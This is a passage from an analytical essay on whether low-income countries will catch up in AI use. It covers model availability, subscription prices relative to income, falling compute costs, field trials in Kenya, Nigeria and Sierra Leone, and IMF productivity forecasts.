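Some evidence suggests that better models can raise use by themselves. Microsoft estimates that the share of South Koreans using AI rose by 43% between June 2025 and March 2026, and it attributes part of the increase to models that handle Korean much better. It gives a similar explanation for Japan, where models' accuracy on professional exams rose from about 51% to over 90% across successive generations. If a company in California can raise use in South Korea by improving its model, it might be able to do the same in low-income countries such as Rwanda.

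But language was one of the few remaining obstacles in Korea and Japan, where people were already online, literate and mostly working in jobs that involve text. The Korean government was also promoting AI, so it's hard to say how much the models contributed. In the firm surveys, managers named weak or uncertain demand most often as an obstacle. AI can help a tailor in Ouagadougou write a better advertisement, but it can't raise the neighbours' incomes, which limit how much they can buy.

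The third argument is that the price of getting a given answer from a model has been falling very fast. If that continues, poor countries will probably be able to afford what rich countries use today, but rich countries will by then be using something more demanding.

In Comin and Mestieri's equation, the steady improvement of a technology raises every country's use by the same proportion, so the ratios between countries don't change. If a fall in price made every country use ten times as much AI, a country that had used a fortieth as much as France would still use a fortieth as much.

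Falling prices close a gap only if rich countries run out of uses before poor ones do. This roughly happened with mobile phones, since few people want a third subscription. It could also happen with occasional chat, because the share of people who use a chatbot can't exceed 100%. But price can't be the main obstacle to occasional chat even now, because basic chat is already free and most people online in low-income countries still don't use it.

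### Reasons it might not

AI also differs from phones and ordinary software in that each use costs the provider money, which works against poor countries. Once a company has written a program, another copy costs almost nothing, so it can sell the program cheaply in poor countries or ignore piracy. A model has to do fresh computation for every answer, and a long job by an agent can take thousands of times as much computation as a short question. Serving someone in Niamey costs about as much as serving someone in Paris, but is likely to bring in much less revenue. An AI company may subsidise questions from people who will never pay, hoping to build a habit or sell advertising, but it has much less reason to give away agents that work for hours.

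Open-weight models remove the AI company's profit margin, but computation still costs money unless the model is small enough to run on a phone. Models that small handle the less demanding tasks.

The other reason is that large gains tend to come from reorganising work around a technology, which takes much longer than acquiring it. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how American factories got little extra productivity from electric motors until the 1920s, decades after the first ones were installed, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the flow of work. Those owners had money, engineers and large markets to justify the trouble. A firm with six workers and a paper ledger has less reason to reorganise and no one assigned to do it.

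AI could be easier to absorb than electricity, because an agent that can operate existing software might need less redesign of the workplace than electric motors did. But it needs software to operate and digital records to read, and many firms in low-income economies keep their records on paper. Agents therefore help most in places that have already adopted earlier digital technology, rather than letting other places leapfrog it. This is the best argument for the forecast that the gap in AI use between rich and poor economies will widen.

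Depth may also have no natural limit. A person can make only one phone call at a time, so phone use in rich countries eventually flattened and other countries could approach that level. A firm can run a hundred AI agents at once and, if they pay for themselves, a thousand next year. The gap in breadth will probably narrow as more people get online, though perhaps so slowly that low-income economies seem to have a lower ceiling for the next decade. For depth, the safest forecast is that the gap will persist, and widening looks more likely than catch-up, because there is no sign yet that the heaviest users in rich countries are close to levelling off.

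## How fast do new AI capabilities reach low-income countries, and how much of them can people afford?

New AI models now reach most low-income countries within days of release. But most people there can afford very little of what these models offer, and falling prices help less than you might expect.

### Where the leading models are on offer

The technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data took 42 years on average to reach a country. People in more than 200 countries had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*.

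The companies' country lists have few gaps. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* included 23 of the 25 low-income economies, all but North Korea and Syria. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba were missing too, so politics and sanctions probably explain the gaps better than poverty does. OpenAI also blocks anyone who uses a payment method from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, so a Syrian living in Uganda could lose access by paying with a Syrian bank card. Google offers the web version of its Gemini chatbot in more than 230 countries and territories.

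Anthropic is more selective. *Where can I access Claude?* lists Burkina Faso, Burundi and Chad, but not Afghanistan, the Central African Republic or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which has more than 100 million people. The company attributed its restrictions to legal, regulatory and security risks in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), but that statement mainly concerned companies under Chinese control, and it's less clear why the DRC is missing. Rich countries sometimes wait too. When Anthropic extended Claude to 95 countries in 2023, VentureBeat noted that Canada wasn't one of them.

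An AI company can release a new model at the same time in every country where it operates. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to all its users in June 2026, the week it launched, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A programmer in Chad could have had it as early as one in California. People in low-income countries who still use old models are therefore more likely to lack the money for a newer one than to be waiting for its release.

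### Models that companies or governments hold back

Anthropic launched a stronger model, Mythos 5, in the same week, but only for selected organisations it calls Glasswing partners. Nobody else could buy access, so almost everyone in rich countries was excluded too. Delays measured from a model's public release therefore understate how far most of the world is behind the best existing AI, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

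A government can also block access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, while its older models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

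So users in Kampala and New York alike lost the newest model for 19 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If AI companies build such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access.

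### How late open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer another route, because anyone can download them regardless of which countries the company supports. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one by this measure, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

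Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them by the length of the tasks they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a longer lag on particular skills.

| What is compared | Lag behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
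| Best American open-weight model, same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |

These delays are short, but the best open models need expensive servers. In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A top consumer card can cost $2,000, more than a year and a half of average income in any low-income economy. A clinic or a small software firm might share a card, but few households could buy one.

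Most firms would instead rent an open model from a hosting company, so they would again pay a monthly bill in dollars. Mozilla puts the price of the best open model at 60% of that of the leading closed one, but a 40% discount is small next to a fortyfold difference in income. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common obstacle was high computing costs, named by 27%. The regional results don't show Africa separately, where the problem is presumably worse.

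### What $20 a month buys, and who can pay it

The standard paid plans from OpenAI and Google cost $20 a month, and both companies now sell a plan for about $5. The table compares these prices with several levels of average income. The first row is the upper limit of the World Bank's low-income group, and the fourth is about where the high-income group begins. The other rows are illustrative.

| Income per head, a year | Income per head, a month | $20 plan | $5 plan |
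|---|---|---|---|
| $1,175 | $98 | 20% of income | 5% |
| $600 | $50 | 40% | 10% |
| $300 | $25 | 80% | 20% |
| $14,375 | $1,198 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| $50,000 | $4,167 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Money goes further in poor countries because food and rent are cheaper, but AI companies set their prices in dollars, so dollar income is the right comparison. Income per head is an average that includes children and others who earn nothing. A teacher or civil servant would find $20 easier to afford than the table suggests, and most farmers would find it harder.

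Cheaper plans came late to low-income countries. Google started selling its AI Plus plan in Indonesia in September 2025 for the equivalent of $4.50 a month, and charges around $5 in most countries, according to BusinessGhana's *Google’s AI Plus now in over 40 countries*. Later that month it added 40 more countries, listed by 9to5Google (2025). Six of them are low-income economies today: Burkina Faso, Mali, Mozambique, Rwanda, Uganda and Yemen. Google has since made the plan available everywhere it sells AI subscriptions. Still, someone earning $600 a year would spend a tenth of their income on the $5 plan, about twenty times the share that someone earning $50,000 spends on the $20 plan.

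Mobile data can cost more than the AI. For someone with $50 a month, the 5-gigabyte package that Mahler and colleagues put at more than 15% of the average budget would cost at least $7.50. Typed chat uses little of that data, but some features of Google's plan need far more. The plan includes 200 gigabytes of online storage, and filling it over a mobile network at that price would cost six months' budget.

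So most people in these countries will use the free versions, which are good enough for occasional questions. But AI companies limit how much free users can do with their best models, and they change those limits often. Paying is also hard because it usually takes a bank card or an app store account, and many people in low-income countries have neither.

Long agent tasks are the least affordable use. If an agent processes 2 million tokens at a hypothetical but reasonable price of $5 per million, the job costs $10. That is a tenth of a month's income at the top of the low-income group, and 40% of a month's income for someone on $300 a year.

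### What a thirteenfold fall in price does

The case for optimism rests on how fast AI prices are falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

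Take two people, one of whom has fifty times as much to spend on AI as the other. The poorer one can afford what the richer one buys today once the price has fallen 50-fold. At 13-fold a year, that takes:

ln(50) ÷ ln(13) = 3.91 ÷ 2.56 = 1.5 years

In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. A budget of $20 a month would have bought 67 such answers at the start and 50,000 at the end. A budget one-fiftieth as large, 40 cents a month, would have bought one answer at the start and 1,000 at the end. The smaller budget would therefore have bought about fifteen times as many answers at the end as the larger one did at the start, but still only one-fiftieth as many as the larger one did by then.

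The gap matters most for the newest capabilities. In the next example, a task that needs today's best models costs $1 now, and its price falls 13-fold each year. Each later generation of models also costs $1 a task when new.

| Tasks affordable each month | Today | In 1.5 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best level, $50 budget | 50 | 2,300 | 110,000 |
| Today's best level, $1 budget | 1 | 47 | 2,200 |
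| Newest level at the time, $50 budget | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Newest level at the time, $1 budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Falling prices shorten the delay to about a year and a half, but the ratio stays at fifty to one on every date and at every level, as it would in Comin and Mestieri's equation.

Assuming that the newest level stays at $1 a task is optimistic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls. Even at the 3-fold rate, a task at the newest level would cost about $5.20 after a year and a half. The $50 budget would still cover nine tasks a month, but the $1 budget wouldn't cover one, so the gap in use would be wider than the fifty-to-one gap in budgets.

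### How sure is the year and a half?

The delay depends on how fast prices fall, and estimates vary. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something new until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* estimates that prices fall between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell around 60-fold in 45 months, or about 3-fold a year.

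| Annual fall in price | Where the figure comes from | Delay for one-fiftieth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Scores that models have only just reached (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months |
| 13-fold | Average (Roodman and Bye) | 1.5 years |
| 5- to 10-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 1.7 to 2.4 years |
| 4.7-fold | Scores first reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 (Mozilla) | 3.6 years |

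A new capability starts in the first row and moves towards the fourth as it ages. If its rate of decline slows steadily over the two years, the delay is about 13 months.

The size of the budget gap matters much less, because the delay grows only with its logarithm. Average incomes differ roughly fifty-fold, but poor people can't spend the same share of their income on AI. Mahler and colleagues' figures imply that food takes about two thirds of the average budget in low-income countries. A 150-fold gap in what people can spend on AI would raise the delay only from 1.5 years to two, and a 500-fold gap would raise it to 2.4. Two countries can therefore be less than two years apart in what people can afford and still differ a hundredfold in how much they use.

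Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Someone also has to set up each task and check the result, and that person's time doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year. Prices can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase for an open model. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that increase undid four to seven months of decline.

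Even a fast fall in price isn't enough to make very expensive tasks affordable. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical case of a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it, $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Even $500 is five months' income in a country at the top of the low-income group. The decline could also slow before the price gets that low, because models below some size are probably too small to do the job.

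### When the gap does close

The fifty-to-one result assumes that people pay for each task and always want more. Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly price. OpenAI found that a heavy user of ChatGPT Plus, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber, for the same $20. A programmer in Kigali who can afford the subscription can therefore use as much as a programmer in Boston on the same plan. Under a flat price, the gap between rich and poor countries is in how many people can afford to subscribe rather than in how much each subscriber can use. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since 2023, so subscribers have benefited from cheaper computation through better models rather than lower prices, and people who can't pay have benefited through better free versions.

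The second assumption fails when an older capability is good enough. Few people have 1,000 hard science questions a month, so the poorer person in the example can already afford as many answers as most people need. Older models are also good enough to read a letter aloud, translate a form or explain a child's homework. Crop-disease apps that run on a phone are another example, and farmers in East Africa already use them on cassava, according to Mozilla. A more powerful model would add little to these uses, and each extra answer costs almost nothing.

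Firms are different because they find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post on a software company's blog, argues that much useful work needs only a good-enough model applied many thousands of times, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic. An insurer in Paris could run such a model over every claim it receives, while a shop in Bamako with forty invoices a month would run out of work for it in minutes. The shop could then afford all the AI it needs but would still use less than the insurer, because it does less business.

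## What would shallow use mean for productivity and income?

In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, poor countries fell further behind in the twentieth century because they used new technologies less intensively. Economists who estimate the gains from AI mostly use a simpler method, which starts from the tasks people do at work.

The best-known estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, an economy's productivity rises by roughly the share of GDP that those tasks account for, multiplied by the average saving on them. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For the United States over ten years, the calculation goes like this:

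- AI can affect about 20% of work, measured by wages.
- Using it is profitable in 23% of that work, which is 4.6% of all work.
- Where firms use AI, it saves 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 15%.
- 4.6% × 15% = 0.7%.

Acemoglu's estimate is the gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same method and got 6.8%. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) compares their assumptions with Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI can affect 60% of tasks, that using it is profitable in half of those, and that it saves 40% of labour costs. Each assumption is between 1.5 and 3 times Acemoglu's, and together they make the result ten times as large.

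### A worked example

To see what shallow use does, we can split the second step into breadth and depth:

productivity gain = share of work AI can affect × breadth × depth × saving

Breadth is the share of workers in the affected jobs who use AI, and depth is the share of their affected work that they do with it. For the rich economy, the share of work affected is Acemoglu's 20%. According to Cerutti and colleagues, 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. Scaling the 20% by that ratio gives about 9% for the low-income economy. The figures for breadth and depth are invented, but their product in the rich economy is 24%, close to Acemoglu's 23%.

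| | Work AI can affect | Breadth | Depth | Saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich economy | 20% | 60% | 40% | 15% | 0.72% |
| Low-income economy | 9% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 0.03% |
| Low-income, with the rich economy's depth | 9% | 10% | 40% | 15% | 0.05% |
| Low-income, with the rich economy's breadth | 9% | 60% | 20% | 15% | 0.16% |
| Low-income, with both | 9% | 60% | 40% | 15% | 0.32% |

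Doubling depth adds only 0.03 percentage points when one worker in ten uses AI, but 0.16 points when six in ten do. So in the poorest countries breadth is the first thing to fix, and shallow use becomes a serious problem only later. Even with the rich economy's breadth and depth, the low-income economy gets less than half the rich economy's gain, because more of its people farm or sell from stalls.

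The weakest part of the example is that the table gives every use of AI the same 15% saving. People probably start with the tasks where AI helps most, so doubling depth may yield less than twice the gain. Labour is cheap in poor countries, so an hour saved there is worth less. Less educated users may also get less from each question. Anthropic (2026) found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the questions, and that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

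Acemoglu's 27% could also be too low, because it comes from early studies of chatbots that helped a person work faster. An agent that does the whole job should save much more. If rich-country firms saved 50% by using agents while firms in the low-income economy still saved 15% by using chat, the gap in gains would grow from about 27-fold to 90-fold. Deeper use would then increase gains in two ways, because people would do more of their work with AI and save more each time.

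*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the formula covers cheaper tasks but ignores faster research, which could double productivity growth if more fields came to rely on computing power. I think that's right about the long run. Poor countries could benefit from faster research even if they use little AI themselves, since a vaccine or drought-resistant seed that AI helped to invent in Boston would work just as well in Niger, provided people there can get it.

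### What happened when people got AI

Field experiments show what people in poorer countries gain from AI in practice, though few of them took place in low-income economies.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half of them got a WhatsApp adviser powered by OpenAI's GPT-4 between May and November 2023. The owners worked in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and 80% had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

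The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on sales or profits. Owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it.

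The results for each group are less certain than the average because each group contains only part of the 640. But if they hold, the saving in the formula is negative for some users, and relying on AI more would make things worse for them. The experiment tested access to AI, and owners decided for themselves how often to ask.

**Tutoring in Nigeria.** De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an after-school programme for first-year pupils in public senior secondary schools in Edo State. For six weeks the pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Their scores on the final test were 0.31 standard deviations higher than those of pupils outside the programme. (A gain of 0.3 standard deviations moves an average pupil ahead of about 12% of the class.)

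The test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, and pupils who use a chatbot for six weeks will learn something about chatbots. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* puts the gain in English alone at 0.23 standard deviations. Only pupils in the programme got extra hours of supervised study, so the experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of more study time.

**Maths lessons in Sierra Leone.** Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that avoids that problem and took place in a low-income economy. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 junior secondary schools. In half of the classrooms, chosen at random, teachers used Google's Gemini for two of the four maths lessons each week, with pupils working in pairs on one device. Total lesson time stayed the same, and teachers in the other classrooms got the same training.

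After about eight weeks of lessons, the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher. The trial had only 48 classrooms, so the plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests, which matters because Google was testing its own product. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trials, lists 1,637 pupils in the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel. It records no link between dropping out and being in a Gemini classroom.

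Google and Fab AI also report a gain of 0.380 for pupils who completed the requested 12 hours, and a gain of 0.016 per hour. These are inconsistent, since 12 hours at 0.016 per hour comes to only 0.19. The 0.380 figure attributes the whole effect to the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours, which assumes that the other 31% learned nothing from the hours they did. The per-hour figure is more believable. Classrooms averaged about 15 hours, so the overall effect of 0.258 is already the result of fairly heavy use.

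Stronger pupils gained more in the trial. The estimated gain was about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. This resembles the Kenyan result and counts against the idea that AI will help most where people know least.

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined how teachers in Sierra Leone used a chatbot voluntarily. It analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers sent to a WhatsApp assistant over 17 months. The study had no comparison group and did not measure what pupils learned.

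The share of teachers using the assistant fell from 70% in the first month to about 25% by the seventeenth. The typical teacher sent three questions a month, while a teacher at the 90th percentile sent 21. These figures leave out about 60 other people who never sent a question after the training day. They also miss some use, since 40% of surveyed teachers had let colleagues ask questions on their phones.

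Teachers elsewhere, who rated the answers without knowing their source, found errors in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the web pages returned by a search. The chatbot's answers also cost 87% less than loading the web pages. Use still settled at a few questions a month, even though the tool was useful, nearly free and in a language that most of the teachers with access to it spoke at home.

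Penda Health, a chain of clinics around Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those results depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' normal work and actively encouraging them to use it.

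Researchers also ran a randomised trial at 16 of the clinics, enrolling patients between April and July 2025, and published the results in June 2026. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe and improved decisions but did not significantly change patients' health in the short term. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to the medical news site ReachMD, which also reports lower spending on antibiotics.

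The tool may still be useful. If the two groups were the same size, those rates would mean roughly 107 failures in one and 97 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. But better decisions don't by themselves amount to better health, and a forecast that treats them as the same will be too high.

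| Study | What it tested | How long the results run |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice, Kenya | Access; owners chose how much to use it | Some months of sales and profits |
| Tutoring, Nigeria | Scheduled use, with extra study time | Six weeks, then one test |
| Maths lessons, Sierra Leone | Scheduled use inside normal lessons | About eight weeks, then one test |
| Teachers' chatbot, Sierra Leone | Access; teachers chose how much to use it | 17 months of use, no outcomes |
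| Clinical support, Kenya (randomised trial) | Use built into clinicians' software | 14 days after each visit |

These studies found clear gains where someone scheduled the use of AI or built it into the work. Where people only had access to it, the studies either detected no average effect or did not measure one. None of them shows a gain that lasted a year.

Research in other countries has the same gap. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a review of 44 studies of AI and learning, 31 of which lasted eight weeks or less. Gains can also reverse when pupils lose access to the AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school pupils. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 48%, but they then did 17% worse than other pupils in an exam without it. In Sierra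 Leone, Gemini mostly asked pupils guiding questions and rarely gave solutions, which may be why pupils did better in the test.

### Forecasts for whole economies

Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF turn the task-based estimates into forecasts for groups of countries. They start from the productivity gain they expect in the United States over ten years, either 1.5% or 4.3%, and scale it:

country's gain = US gain × (preparedness ÷ US preparedness) × (exposure ÷ US exposure) × access

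Exposure is the share of jobs that AI can affect a lot. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 unless a country has trouble getting AI. The results then go into a model of the world economy that adds investment and trade.

| Extra GDP after ten years | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
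| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Asia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| "Low-income countries" | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

None of the countries in the low-income group is among the World Bank's 25 low-income economies. The group consists of Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal. Countries such as Chad and Malawi are in the last row with every other country that Cerutti and colleagues didn't list, and the model assigns that row the low-income group's exposure and preparedness. The IMF therefore has no separate forecast for low-income economies, and 2.2% is the closest thing to one.

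The formula has no term for depth of use, so preparedness stands in for both depth and breadth. The low-income group scores 0.35 and the United States 0.77, so an exposed job in a low-income country gets 45% of the American gain. (Elsewhere the paper gives the group's score as 0.38, which would make it 49%.) Both figures are near the top of the 30% to 50% range that the history of computers, phones and the internet suggests for the average non-Western country, so they are generous for the poorest countries.

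The formula is a simple product, so anyone can put in a lower number. I weighted each sector's published exposure by its share of GDP, which makes the group's exposure 59% of the American level, and then varied the other factor.

| Gain per exposed job, relative to the US | Productivity gain, low case | Productivity gain, high case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 45% (as Cerutti and colleagues assume) | 0.4% | 1.2% |
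| 20% (the historical trend line for AI) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

At 20%, the gain over a decade is less than half the IMF's figure. Even in the high case, the gain is 0.05 percentage points a year, too small to notice in a country's growth figures.

Shallow use would shrink the GDP gain proportionally less than the productivity gain, because in the model poor countries also benefit from other countries' growth. In one scenario, Cerutti and colleagues cut access to 0.5 for poor and emerging economies other than China, which has the same effect in the formula as halving the depth of use. The productivity gain halves, but the low-income group's extra GDP falls only from 2.7% to roughly 1.7%. A linear extrapolation to a tenth of the baseline productivity gain leaves about 0.9%, most of which would come from trade and investment rather than from AI use within the country. This estimate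 is rough because the scenario also restricts emerging economies.

A second IMF study measures what people already do with AI. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used a million conversations with Claude from one week in February 2026, sorted by country and type of work. They multiplied the number of conversations by the hours each kind saves and by local wages. For example, changing existing software saves 3.2 hours per conversation and answering a customer's question saves 0.3 hours. The value of the time saved, as a share of GDP, comes to:

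- 4.2% in high-income countries
- about 0.6% in middle-income countries
- 0.1% in low-income countries

For someone at the top of the low-income group, with an income of $1,175, that last figure is worth a little over a dollar a year.

Unlike the first study's numbers, these reflect depth, because someone who has ten long conversations counts for more than someone who has one. But they can't separate depth from breadth. Fan and Nguyen find that about 84% of the increase in value between November 2025 and February 2026 came from more conversations, which could mean more users or more conversations per user.

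The 4.2% is probably too high as a measure of output. Claude estimated the hours saved, and an hour saved isn't always an hour of extra work. Fan and Nguyen cite surveys in four rich countries in which most firms have seen no measurable effect on productivity so far. On the other hand, Fan and Nguyen leave out firms that connect Claude directly to their software, where the deepest use happens.

The 0.1% estimate may be too low. Fan and Nguyen extrapolate from Claude to all AI by assuming that Claude handles a quarter of professional AI conversations in every country. People in low-income countries probably use Claude less and free services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek more. If Claude's share there were 5%, the estimate would be 0.5% of GDP, still only an eighth of the rich-country figure.

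The gains are also narrowly shared. Fan and Nguyen calculate an index that is 0 when the time saved is spread across occupations in proportion to employment, and close to 1 when it all goes to the best-paid occupations. The United States scores 0.49. In Uganda, virtually all of the gain goes to a small group of professionals. The index is falling faster in countries where English is an official language, by about 0.005 every three months. At that rate, the extra decline would take some 25 years to equal the gap between Uganda and the United States.

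Other institutions also expect smaller gains in poorer countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attributes this to the small size of knowledge-intensive services there. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that emerging economies gain less because of their mix of industries and because they are less prepared. I wouldn't count these as separate confirmations of the IMF forecast, because all three combine a measure of exposure with a measure of readiness, and poor countries score low on both.

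### Can a little AI do a lot of good?

The best argument against these small numbers is that they are based on the labour AI saves. That makes sense in a rich country, where the alternative to an AI answer is usually a person who costs more, but in a low-income country the alternative is often no answer. If a nurse who earns $2 an hour gets advice in ten minutes instead of an hour, Fan and Nguyen's method would count a gain of $1.67, even if the advice saved a life.

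Sierra Leone has 42 pupils for each primary teacher, and only 19% of the teachers Björkegren and colleagues surveyed had a bachelor's degree. The World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Development* (2025) expects AI to have only modest effects on output in the short run, and smaller ones in poorer countries, but suggests that it could matter a lot in places like this, where good teaching and health care are hard to find.

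The maths trial supports this, and it used very little AI. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages in total. At a guess of 200 tokens a message, and leaving out reasoning tokens, that is 23 million tokens, or about as much as a dozen long jobs by a software agent. By any measure based on tokens, 871 pupils over nine weeks were trivial users, yet their maths improved by an amount that Google and Fab AI compare to more than a year of normal progress. (Pupils in poor countries often learn little in a year, so a modest gain in test scores converts into a lot of "years".)

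Token counts will therefore understate the benefits of this kind of use. GDP will too, at least for a while, because children don't earn anything. Suppose better teaching raised the future earnings of every pupil by 2%, and that people work for 45 years. Each year one forty-fifth of the workforce would retire and be replaced by people who earn 2% more. Wages would be about 0.4% higher after ten years and 2% higher after 45, or sooner with a young and growing workforce. A gain of 0.4% is four times Fan and Nguyen's estimate of the value of all the time that AI now saves in low-income countries. But if the programme took a few years to set up, almost none of that gain would fall within the IMF's ten-year window.

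People in poor countries do seem to use AI this way. Anthropic found that coursework makes up a bigger share of Claude use in the lowest-income countries than in richer ones, although work is the most common use overall.

Modest use can bring large gains, but someone has to pick the right task and organise the work around it. The trial supplied shared devices and a day of training, while in 2020 only 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access. Teachers led every lesson. When teachers had their own chatbot and no timetable for using it, most gradually stopped. Organising the work takes money and management, which low-income countries are short of, though it costs far less than giving everyone a subscription.

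The case is weaker for businesses. An AI adviser made no detectable difference on average for the Kenyan owners, even though they had little access to expert advice and so should have been the people it helps most.

### Service exports

Poor countries could also lose income because of AI that other people use. Many sell services to richer countries, including call centres, bookkeeping, transcription and software work. The World Bank thinks that AI could let workers in poor countries do more demanding jobs for foreign clients, or let those clients do the work in their own countries.

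Suppose a task takes 100 minutes. An American worker at $30 an hour does it for $50, and a Kenyan worker at $3 an hour does it for $5. If managing a supplier abroad costs an American firm $12 per task, outsourcing saves $33. Now suppose AI cuts the human part of the task to 20 minutes for both workers. The American cost is $10 and the Kenyan cost is $1, so the $9 difference no longer covers the $12. The Kenyan worker is as productive as the American one but loses the contract, because a lower wage saves less when the task takes less labour.

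In the hopeful version, AI makes the Kenyan worker good enough to do jobs that clients wouldn't have sent abroad before, such as preparing accounts that an American charges $60 an hour for. Kenya's lower wages are then an advantage again. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of each job AI does. If it helps with part of a job, poor countries can sell more kinds of work, but if agents do nearly all of it, wages hardly matter.

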